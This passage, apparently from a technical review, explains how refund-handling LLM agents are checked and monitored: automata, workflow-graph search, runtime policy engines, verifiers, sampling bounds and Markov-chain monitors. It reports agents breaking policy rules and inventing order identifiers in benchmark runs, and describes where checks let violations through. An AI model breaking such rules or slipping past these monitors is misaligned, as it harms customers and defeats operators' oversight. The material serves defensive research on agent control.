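A policy engine applies its rules just before an action takes effect. An operator can also run deterministic checks earlier, on the agent's plan, and later, on what the agent did. The timing determines what information a check has. Before a run, the operator may know every sequence of steps the agent can take, but doesn't yet have a customer's message. During the run, the software has the exact order number and amount of the next action, but not the actions that will follow. Afterwards, the whole trace is available, but it is too late to prevent a wrong refund.

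### One rule as an automaton

Take the rule that the agent must look up an order before refunding it. A deterministic finite automaton can represent this rule. It is a machine that is always in one of a few states, and each event moves it to a definite next state. For an order $o$, it needs three states: not looked up (N), looked up (L) and violated (V). It starts in N, and only two events change its state:

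$$N \xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{lookup}(o)\;} L, \qquad N \xrightarrow{\;\mathrm{refund}(o)\;} V$$

Only a successful lookup counts, so if the database returns an error, the automaton stays in N. The software runs one copy of the automaton for each order. The table shows the states of the copies for orders 17 and 71 during a trace that obeys the rule and a trace that breaks it.

| Trace | Event | Order 17 | Order 71 |
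|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Start | N | N |
| | Look up order 17 | L | N |
| | Refund order 17 | L | N |
| | Email the customer | L | N |
| Bad | Start | N | N |
| | Look up order 17 | L | N |
| | Refund order 71 | L | V |

In the bad trace, the copy for order 71 is still in N when the refund arrives, so it moves to V and stays there. A program that reads recorded traces would report this violation only after it happened. A policy engine can prevent it by computing the next state before passing an action on, and blocking the action if that state is V.

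### Checking every path before a run

Some developers fix the agent's workflow in advance as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a language model call, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts such graphs from four frameworks for building agents and checks them without running the agent.

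Several of its checks need only the graph's layout and the type of each step. In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails, and a developer adds a step that drafts replies to the less urgent ones but forgets to connect it to the step that sends the replies, so the agent would stop silently after drafting. A test would reveal this only if it included a less urgent email. The program finds the dead end by following the graph's edges and prints the path to it.

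To check a rule about the order of actions, the program follows the graph and the automaton together. Suppose the shop's workflow has six nodes in a chain: start, sort the message, look up the order, refund, email, end. A developer has added a shortcut from sorting to the refund for returning customers. The program records each node it reaches, paired with the automaton's state after that node. It begins at (start, N) and moves to (sort, N). It then follows the chain through (lookup, L), (refund, L), (email, L) and (end, L), which all obey the rule. When it follows the shortcut instead, it reaches (refund, V) and reports the path from start through sort to refund as a violation.

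Six nodes and three states allow at most 18 pairs. A loop in the graph would create infinitely many paths, but the search would still end once it had visited every reachable pair. If none of those pairs contains V, no path through the graph breaks the rule. Testing cannot establish this for every path. When Xavier and colleagues applied 15 policies to their workflows, the search found one violation that ten random runs of the workflow had missed.

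However, the graph's nodes contain the names of tools but not their arguments, so the search can prove only the looser formula from earlier, that some lookup comes before every refund. Order numbers exist only during a run, so the shop has to compare them then. The search also treats every branch as possible, so it may report a path that no customer could take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

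The method also needs a fixed graph. If the refund agent can choose its next tool, its graph has an edge from the language model to each of the three tools. The search will then always report a path straight to the refund, even if a policy engine would block the refund. Dantas and colleagues note that most realistic agents plan during the run, in response to what they find. The shop could give up some of that flexibility and use a fixed workflow for refunds, since the procedure hardly varies.

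Xavier and colleagues report that the program found structural defects in 5 of 18 benchmark workflows (27 per cent) and no human approval step in 10 (55 per cent). The researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so these figures don't estimate how common such faults are in practice. The approval check is also crude, because it only tests whether the graph contains an approval step. Some of the workflows it flagged were for low-risk tasks that arguably need none. A stricter option requires an approval step on every path to a sensitive tool, which is closer to what the shop needs for refunds above 200 dollars.

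One of the example policies also has the kind of specification error described earlier. It is supposed to require approval for software deployments, but its formula requires the approval to come after the deployment.

### Verifying the rules before a run

When the agent has no fixed workflow, engineers can still verify the rules that will govern it. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a language model to turn a request in plain English into a policy function in Python, together with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. Their system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the function until it passes them. Finally, a program verifier tries to prove

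$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\; p\; \{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

which means that if the preconditions hold when the function $p$ starts, it will finish and the postconditions will hold. If the proof fails, the verifier's error report goes back to the language model for another attempt.

For the lookup rule, the function could take the order number of a proposed refund and a list of the orders already looked up. The postcondition would be that the function returns "allow" only if the number is on the list. During a run, the verified function checks each proposed refund before the refund is issued.

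The proof covers the function but not the data it receives. In the experiments, a language model fills in the function's arguments, because an agent's data may be unstructured text. If that model puts order 71 on the list by mistake, the function allows the refund and the proof is still correct. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code copy the list from the trace. Errors in interpreting the request are harder to remove, because language models write both the function and its conditions from that request. The same misreading can appear in both, and the verifier will then prove that they agree.

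### Checking each action before it executes

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simple format for rules that apply during a run. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the language model re-examine its plan, a response that can vary from run to run.

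With hand-written rules, the system prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions in one benchmark, every hazardous action in a set of robot tasks and every traffic violation in tests of self-driving agents. Each check took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, caught only 71.0 per cent of the hazards in the robot tasks (their recall), although 95.6 per cent of the actions they flagged were hazardous (their precision).

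A deterministic check can also raise false alarms if it relies on an incomplete record. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker for shell commands, the text instructions many agents use to operate a computer. Two exact tests check whether the shell can parse the command and whether the program it names is installed. They caught half of the invalid commands and never rejected a valid one. A third test looks up each of the command's options in that program's help text. With this test added, the checker caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but rejected 10.0 per cent of valid ones, always because it had failed to extract a real option from the help text.

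Althoubi reduces false alarms by letting the checker abstain when its evidence is ambiguous. Giving no verdict on one confusing type of option lowered the false alarm rate to 7.0 per cent without reducing detection. However, detection could not have fallen on this benchmark, because none of its invalid commands contained an invalid option of that type. A more general proposal is to block an action only when an exact test fails, and otherwise to attach a warning. For the refund agent, an order number that does not exist would justify a block, while a reason code missing from a list that nobody has updated for months would justify only a warning.

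The way an action names its target affects whether a check can catch a mistake. Althoubi also tested code edits on files that had changed slightly since the agent read them. After a shift of one line, edits that located code by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact code they were replacing never changed the wrong place, because they failed visibly when the quotation did not match. A refund tool should therefore take a product code rather than "the second item on the order", which would refer to a different product if the shop cancelled the first item.

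Even a perfect check of each action cannot account for actions the agent has not yet proposed. Suppose the shop allows one refund per order, and an order arrives with a broken mug and a broken plate. If the agent proposes a refund for the mug and then another for the plate, the engine allows the first but has to block the second, although the shop owes the customer for both. If the agent had submitted its whole plan first, a checker could have found the conflict in time to combine the two refunds. But an agent can rarely submit a complete plan, because its later steps depend on what its lookups return.

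### Constraining what the language model generates

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each action before it runs and can produce a different one. Its rules can require one tool call to come before or after another, and can refer to earlier results and the shop's current records. For example, the agent may retrieve an order only after an identity search has returned the customer who owns that order. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

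When the language model proposes a call $a$, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far, $\tau$, and uses the solver Z3 to find out whether any continuation $\beta$ would satisfy the rules $\Psi$:

$$\exists \beta:\; \tau a \beta \models \Psi$$

If no such continuation exists, the call does not execute. This gives the same verdicts as the automaton for the lookup rule, but the two methods differ on a rule such as "every refund must be followed by a confirmation email". The solver allows the refund because the agent can still send the email later. If the agent then tries to end the conversation without sending it, the solver finds that the trace cannot end there and the software records an error. The software cannot make the agent send the email, as Schneider's theorem implies.

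This lookahead would not have helped with the mug and the plate. The solver checks only whether the rules can still be satisfied, and after the first refund the agent can satisfy all of them by ending the conversation. The solver would therefore allow that refund even if it left the customer unable to get what they are owed.

How Agent-C handles a rejected call depends on the operator's access to the language model. With an open-weight model, it uses constrained generation, in which software controls which outputs the model can produce. Agent-C goes back to the start of the rejected call, discards those tokens and generates a different call. Rented models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C rejects the call and prompts the model again. After a set number of failures, it adds an error message to the conversation.

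Kamath and colleagues proved that every call either version releases keeps the trace compliant. The proof assumes that no other process changes the shop's records while Agent-C is using them. Two simultaneous conversations with the same customer would violate that assumption, just as they can push a shared total over its cap.

### Checking results after execution

After a run ends, a program can test the final records against invariants. For instance, every refund should belong to an existing order, and every order marked as refunded should have a matching payment. A failed test shows that something went wrong, even if nobody yet knows which action caused it.

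An agent can also break a rule without leaving any sign in the final records. If it refunds order 17 before looking it up, the database ends in the same state as if the agent had followed the rule. τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so it would count this run as a success. Finding the violation requires checking the trace, for example by running the automaton over the log.

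Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, combine the two checks in one measure, the safe success rate:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,(1 - V_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if task $i$ ended in the correct state and 0 otherwise, and $V_i$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule during the task. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 15 of those 80 has a success rate of 80 per cent and a safe success rate of 65 per cent.

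The trace and the shop's database record what the software requested, so they don't prove that money moved. Reconciliation means matching them against the payment provider's ledger, which records what the provider paid. The type of mismatch suggests what went wrong.

| Agent's trace | Payment ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of €18 | Refund of €18 | The records agree |
| Refund of €18 | Nothing | The payment failed or is still pending |
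| Nothing | Refund of €18 | Someone or something issued a refund without using the agent |
| Refund of €18 | Two refunds of €18 | The software sent the request again after a timeout |

The third row matters most for the guarantee, because an unexplained refund in the ledger is direct evidence that some refunds bypass the policy engine. The shop can prevent the duplicate in the last row by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment system accept each number only once.

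If a check finds a fault, the shop can reverse some of the agent's actions. Restoring an order's earlier status is easy, unless staff have since changed the record and simply restoring it would erase their work. A payment is harder to reverse, because the shop has to ask for the money back and the customer may refuse. After an email, the shop can only send a correction. The agent's software should take the reversible steps first. It can update the order, test the invariants, and only then send the payment and the email.

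Checks on results can also let an agent stop for a stated reason instead of continuing until it runs out of steps. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on questions that take four steps of research. Without checks, the agent answered none of ten questions, and every run ended at a step or length limit. With checks on each result and on the final answer, it answered eight and declined the other two. Deterministic checks made eight of the nine corrections in the study. The evidence is weak because the study had only 47 runs on five distinct questions, and the checked agents also had extra controls on repeated actions.

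### The verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe action does not complete the customer's task. Sah and colleagues measured how often agents avoid unsafe actions and also complete the task, using τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared an agent that has no verifier with two designs in which a verifier judges each proposed action and can send it back with a reason. In one of these designs, the verifier's prompt also contains the company's policy, and the table compares this design with the agent that has no verifier.

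| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that verifiers intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate stayed below 5 per cent in most settings. The rate of recovery after a block ranged from 21 per cent down to near zero. The verifier designs also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the direct agent, an increase the researchers call the verifier tax.

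Dantas and colleagues consider this the most consequential finding in the research on enforcement, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has replicated it. The data do not support their summary that enforcement reduces safe success because blocked agents find other unsafe routes. With no verifier, safe success was already between 0.0 and 2.6 per cent, and the agents broke rules in nearly all their successful runs on three of the four sets of tasks. In the table, safe success never fell when the researchers added a verifier.

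The verifier also differed from the checks described above. It was the same small language model as the agent, with a different prompt, and it applied different rules from the script that graded the runs. Its prompt required it to approve searches that identify a customer, but the script counted such a search as a violation if the agent had invented the identifiers. Invented identifiers appeared in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, so a verifier that followed its instructions could hardly have raised the safe success rate there. For the same reason, the 94 per cent figure cannot mean that only 6 per cent of all violations got through.

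The recovery rates are less striking given that the agents usually failed even without a rejection. In the two verifier designs, runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error succeeded 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent for runs with a rejection but no tool error, so a rejection made little difference. The near-zero recovery of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks is based on only three safety rejections.

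After three rejections in a row, the software accepted the agent's last proposal. This odd design choice made little difference, because it affected only 28 runs, and counting those runs as failures would have changed the outcome of only one.

The extra cost is better established than the effect on safety. The study also shows why an operator should not report an interception rate alone, since the rate can be high even when hardly any customers get a correct and compliant result.

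### Blocking an action or replacing it

The results for Agent-C seem to show the opposite. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent. What Kamath and colleagues call utility, the share of tasks the agent completed while following the rules, rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. Utility rose from 71.0 to 73.6 per cent for retail tasks and from 38.0 to 42.8 per cent for airline tasks. The average of these results, weighted by the number of tasks, also rises, from about 61 to 64 per cent, though both figures are lower than the headline ones.

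Agent-C enforces the same policy that the researchers used for grading, so its proof already implies 100 per cent conformance if the formal rules are right. The gain in utility is more informative, because the proof does not imply that agents will complete more tasks.

Dantas and colleagues attribute the gain to Agent-C's ability to generate a compliant action in place of a forbidden one. That cannot fully explain the contrast with the verifier tax, because with GPT-5, Agent-C rejected the call and prompted the model again, and the agents in the other study could also revise each rejected action. The two studies differ more clearly in the ability of the agents and in the checker, which was a solver in one and a small language model in the other.

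Kamath and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either model in the verifier tax study. Its safe success rates make it possible to compare blocking with replacement:

| Enforcement on Qwen3-8B | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| AgentSpec rules that block the call | 29.4% | 26.7% |
| Agent-C, reject and prompt again | 36.5% | 36.7% |
| Agent-C, constrained generation | 42.1% | 39.3% |

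Blocking alone more than doubled the safe success rate, so a small model can benefit from enforcement without a special way to replace actions. Constrained generation added 5.6 points on retail tasks and 2.5 on airline tasks compared with prompting again under the same rules. The difference between AgentSpec and Agent-C is harder to interpret because only Agent-C's rules can refer to the current state of the records. Replacement probably helps, but these results do not show how much. One exception to the pattern is airline tasks with the larger Qwen3-32B, where AgentSpec reached 38.7 per cent and Agent-C 35.8.

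Model size alone therefore does not explain safe success rates near zero. It may still explain part of the gap, since Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might recover better from a block. The studies also used different models to simulate customers, one a 7-billion-parameter model and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a weak simulator can make a task harder by giving confused answers. A fair test would keep the agent, the simulated customers and the rules the same, and vary only what happens after a violation. It would also need newer models, because even GPT-5 is now well behind the best available.

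Tasks take longer under Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, they averaged 480 seconds, compared with 409 under AgentSpec and 333 with no enforcement. Prompting the model again uses more tokens than constrained generation, because the model has to process the whole conversation each time.

These results suggest that the refund agent's deterministic engine should return a reason for each block and a permitted next step, such as "order 71 has not been looked up; look it up first". If the agent repeats a mistake, the engine should pass the conversation to a person. In the 28 runs that reached three rejections in a row, the verifier returned the same reason every time, so Sah and colleagues concluded that more attempts would not have helped.

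They also propose a deterministic check for invented identifiers, which would compare every customer or order number with the trace and reject any that did not appear in an earlier tool result. The shop would have to exempt the first lookup, where the number comes from the customer's message. The check would stop the agent from using a made-up order number later, but not from choosing the wrong one of two orders it had already looked up.

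## Estimating how often the agent will fail

A policy engine can block a refund above the cap, but it cannot determine whether the customer was owed the money. The shop wants fewer than 0.1 per cent of conversations to end in an unjustified refund. To find out whether the agent meets this requirement, reviewers have to check a sample of conversations and use it to estimate the overall rate.

### Bounds from a sample

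Suppose reviewers check $n$ conversations drawn at random and find no unjustified refund. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, a clean sample has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would be only 5 per cent likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. With 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1 per cent, so the agent could still be making about ten unjustified refunds a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean conversations, which is 300 days of the shop's entire traffic. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing them would take 100,000 hours.

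*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the exact version of this bound to a program that translates requirements into an engineering modelling language. After repeated corrections, all 604 test cases passed the program's checker, which puts the failure rate below 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The paper limits the claim to cases drawn from the mixture of prompts and language models it tested.

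A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If reviewers find one unjustified refund in 3,000 conversations, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.16 per cent. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, they would need to review about 4,700 conversations in total and find no further failures.

A small sample can also lead the shop to reject a good agent. An agent that fails in 0.05 per cent of conversations, half the permitted rate, has a 22 per cent chance of handling 3,000 conversations without a failure. At 0.01 per cent, its chance is 74 per cent. The shop should use a larger sample if it expects a few failures, and should set the size in advance. If reviewers keep adding conversations until the bound looks acceptable, they can no longer have 95 per cent confidence in it.

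Other requirements concern common events, such as the share of customers whose cases the agent resolves before the deadline. For these, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is large enough whatever the true share is:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) and $\delta = 0.05$, the shop needs 18,445 conversations, less than two days of traffic. A program can read the case status, so most of this check takes little effort.

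Halving the margin of error requires four times as many conversations. Estimating the failure rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.84 million conversations, although 3,000 conversations without a failure are enough to bound the rate of a rare failure at 0.1 per cent. Hoeffding's formula gives a larger number because it also covers failure rates near 50 per cent, where samples vary most.

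### Which runs count as independent

Running the same conversation many times gives less information than running many different ones. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that an agent built on a cheap language model succeeded on 29.6 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks in a single trial, but on only 8.0 per cent in all five trials. If the agent had the same 29.6 per cent chance on every task in every trial, it would have succeeded all five times on only 0.2 per cent of tasks, so some tasks must be much easier for it than others.

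*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general result. Let $\xi$ be a condition that several trials share, such as the difficulty of the task, and let $p(\xi)$ be the success rate under that condition. The probability that all $k$ trials succeed is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\xi)^k\big] \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[p(\xi)]\big)^k$$

and the two sides are equal for $k \ge 2$ only if the success rate is the same under every condition. A clean set of repeated runs is therefore more likely than the formula for independent runs implies. If the shop runs 300 old conversations ten times each, it can't treat them as 3,000 independent conversations. The agent might mishandle every order that someone bought as a gift, and if none of the 300 conversations involves a gift, repeating them will never reveal the problem.

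*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that standard sampling theory does not apply directly to agents, partly because each step depends on the steps before it. The shop therefore has good reason not to count the steps of one conversation as separate observations, but it can count whole conversations instead. The paper also objects that identical instructions can lead to different plans, but different results can still be independent, as with repeated rolls of a die.

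The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* points out that tools often return no error when the agent breaks a policy rule. If reviewers catch only half of the unjustified refunds, 3,000 reviews that find no failures support a bound of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

### How risk accumulates over many steps

A small risk at each step can become a large risk over a long run. If each step fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps is

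$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step has a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the total risk over 200 steps is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent. A refund conversation with ten steps would have a risk of about 1 per cent, or 100 failed conversations a day. To keep the risk per conversation at 0.1 per cent, the shop would need a risk per step of about 0.01 per cent.

These figures change if failures tend to occur together. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the risk that a run fails at least once can be as low as 0.1 per cent, if the same runs fail at every step, or as high as 20 per cent, if no run fails more than once. It cannot exceed 20 per cent whether or not the failures are independent, so a cautious operator can add up the risks of the steps.

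*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is a lower bound on the probability of at least one failure in $n$ steps if the risk at every step is at least $\varepsilon$, whatever happened earlier. The paper stresses that constant risk is a modelling assumption, and that it is wrong for a deterministic guardrail, which blocks the same input on every retry. If the refund agent proposes €180 for the €18 mug 200 times, the policy engine blocks every attempt. A classifier whose output varies between attempts might eventually let it through.

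### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too little data for a reliable estimate.

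Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them.

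A refund agent is closer to this exception than a flight computer is, because the shop can run thousands of simulated conversations in parallel. But Butler and Finelli also note that testers have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Here, a human reviewer has to judge whether each refund was justified. Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones.

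Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period without failures implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they calculated that after a failure-free period $t_0$, the probability that a further period $t$ is also free of failures is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If we count conversations instead of hours, then after 3,000 clean conversations there is a 50 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will be clean and a 23 per cent chance that all 10,000 conversations in a day will be. The same calculation gives a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below $3/n$, which matches the bound above.

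An observer with good earlier evidence can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of its strength comes from that evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who can test a system for only a thousand hours wants to claim that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To reach that conclusion, they must essentially have believed it before the test began.

Repairing each fault as it appears helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first. As testers repaired one command and control system, its estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for another program and found that reaching the reliability needed for flight would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

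A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the shop rewrites the agent's prompt after an unjustified refund, the change may affect any conversation, so the shop can no longer use earlier conversations without failures to bound the failure rate.

If a program can check a rule, the shop is therefore better off enforcing the rule than relying on tests to rule out rare and serious failures. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems. They knew of no such problem in 1993, but the refund cap now comes close to being one.

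### Estimating rarer failures with fewer runs

Some methods get more information from each run. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations before it releases a new model. OpenAI keeps the beginning of a conversation from an earlier model and has the new model write the next response. For categories of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the failure rates in these responses predicted the rates after release better than other methods did. The new model is also about as likely to suspect a test in a replay as in ordinary use, while many conventional tests are easy to recognise.

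The shop could replay old conversations up to the point where the agent decides on a refund. It could not simply continue from there, because the customer's next recorded message was a response to a different reply. A replay also needs as many conversations as any other sample, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method loses resolution when failures are rare enough.

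Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common and then correcting for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. The method draws outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ from an altered model that fails more often, and weights each failure by how much less likely it is in the original model:

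$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{fail}(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the output in the original and altered models, and $\mathrm{fail}(y_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model refunds €180 for the mug once in 100,000 attempts, and the altered model does so in 20 per cent of attempts. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.20, or 0.00005. A thousand draws from the altered model give about 200 failures, and $200 \times 0.00005 / 1{,}000$ gives the correct rate of 0.00001. A thousand draws from the original model would probably contain no failures, giving an estimate of zero. If they contained one, the estimate would be 0.1 per cent, a hundred times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this tendency to produce estimates that are far too low or far too high as the main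 weakness of plain sampling.

The altered model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original, or the estimate will be too low. The estimate also applies to only one prompt, like the proved bounds on output probabilities described earlier, but the shop needs a failure rate across all its customers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for the variety of queries by extrapolating from the ones they test. They estimate the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more queries. Their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, so a test on 3,000 conversations could help the shop predict the highest failure probability among 3 million. The prediction assumes the trend continues, so it is useful for finding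 problems early but is not a bound like $3/n$.

### Calculating risk from a chain of states

An operator can study the steps that lead to a failure rather than count only how runs end. Probabilistic model checking does this with a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a finite set of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Kwiatkowska (2025) notes in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* that the standard tools, such as PRISM and Storm, work only on models built from states. The operator therefore has to reduce each conversation to a sequence of states and count the moves between them.

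Suppose the shop has 5,000 recorded traces and wants to know how often the agent attempts a refund without looking up the order.

| From | To | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Order looked up | 4,900 | 0.98 |
| Start | Lookup skipped | 100 | 0.02 |
| Lookup skipped | Refund attempted | 10 | 0.10 |
| Lookup skipped | Conversation ends without a refund attempt | 90 | 0.90 |

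Let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually reaching the bad state, "refund attempted", from state $s$. It is 1 in the bad state itself and 0 in the states from which the agent can no longer reach it, which here include "order looked up". For every other state,

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$$

This gives $x_{\text{skipped}} = 0.10$ and $x_{\text{start}} = 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002$. The agent attempts such a refund in 0.2 per cent of conversations, or about 20 a day. The policy engine blocks every attempt, so none of these refunds is paid.

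Real chains often contain loops. Suppose that after skipping the lookup, the agent returns to the start half the time, still attempts a refund 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise ends the conversation. Then $x_{\text{skipped}} = 0.10 + 0.5\,x_{\text{start}}$ and $x_{\text{start}} = 0.02\,x_{\text{skipped}}$, so $x_{\text{start}}$ is about 0.202 per cent. A model checker solves such equations for thousands of states.

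In the simple example, the shop could have got the same 0.2 per cent by dividing 10 attempts by 5,000 traces. The chain is useful because it also gives the risk partway through a conversation. That risk is 10 per cent once the agent has skipped the lookup, which is high enough to justify a warning. The shop can also use the chain to estimate the effect of a change. If a new instruction halved the number of skipped lookups and changed nothing else, the rate would fall to 0.1 per cent.

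The chain doesn't remove the uncertainty of a small sample. Ten attempts in 5,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1 and 0.4 per cent. If the shop had seen no attempts, the estimated probability would be zero and the model checker would report that the failure was impossible. Developers often avoid this with Laplace smoothing, which adds one to the count of every possible move. If there are two possible moves after a skipped lookup, and none of 100 skipped lookups led to a refund attempt, the estimate becomes 1/102, or about 1 per cent. This is safer than zero, but the estimate is above zero only because of the smoothing rule.

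### ProbGuard and AgentGuard

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, use such a chain to predict violations while an agent is running. Before deployment, the system works as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe state by true-or-false conditions. For a household robot, it might be that the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and more than ten minutes have passed.
2. The software converts each moment in the recorded traces into a list of true and false values, which is the state at that moment.
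3. It counts the moves between states and applies Laplace smoothing to the moves that are physically possible.
4. PRISM calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.

During a run, the monitor looks up the probability for the current state, which takes less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent. If the probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

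ProbGuard comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ is the one calculated from the learned chain, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The algorithm is supposed to keep collecting traces until every state has enough visits for this to hold. The number of visits needed depends on how much a small error in one move can affect the final result. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the household agents needed between 530 and 100,000 traces. For the driving system, smoothing would have required an impractical number, so the researchers used plain frequencies and accepted a guarantee that covers only the property being checked. This takes 185 to 1,016 traces, and Hoeffding's formula also gives 185 for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

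The experiments used only 30 traces for each task or driving scenario, too few for the guarantee to apply to the learned chains. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful with little data. Even with enough traces, an error of ten percentage points would be too large for the shop, because a calculated risk of 0.2 per cent could then mean a true risk of 10 per cent.

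The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, in a simulated home.

| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent. The agent completed 47.74 per cent of its tasks, and the often quoted figure of 80.4 per cent is that rate relative to the agent's completion rate without a monitor. Warning the agent at the strict threshold led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at the looser threshold. This fits the earlier evidence that agents do better when they get a chance to choose another action. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.37 per cent reduction as evidence for runtime monitoring, but note that it comes from a single study of household agents.

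The driving tests used Apollo, a system of neural networks and hand-written rules with no language model. They therefore show that the method works on other software, but not how well it predicts an agent's failures. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The average warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation in the best of seven scenarios and 0.01 seconds before it in the worst. A threshold of 0.7 raised the longest average warning time to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor then raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

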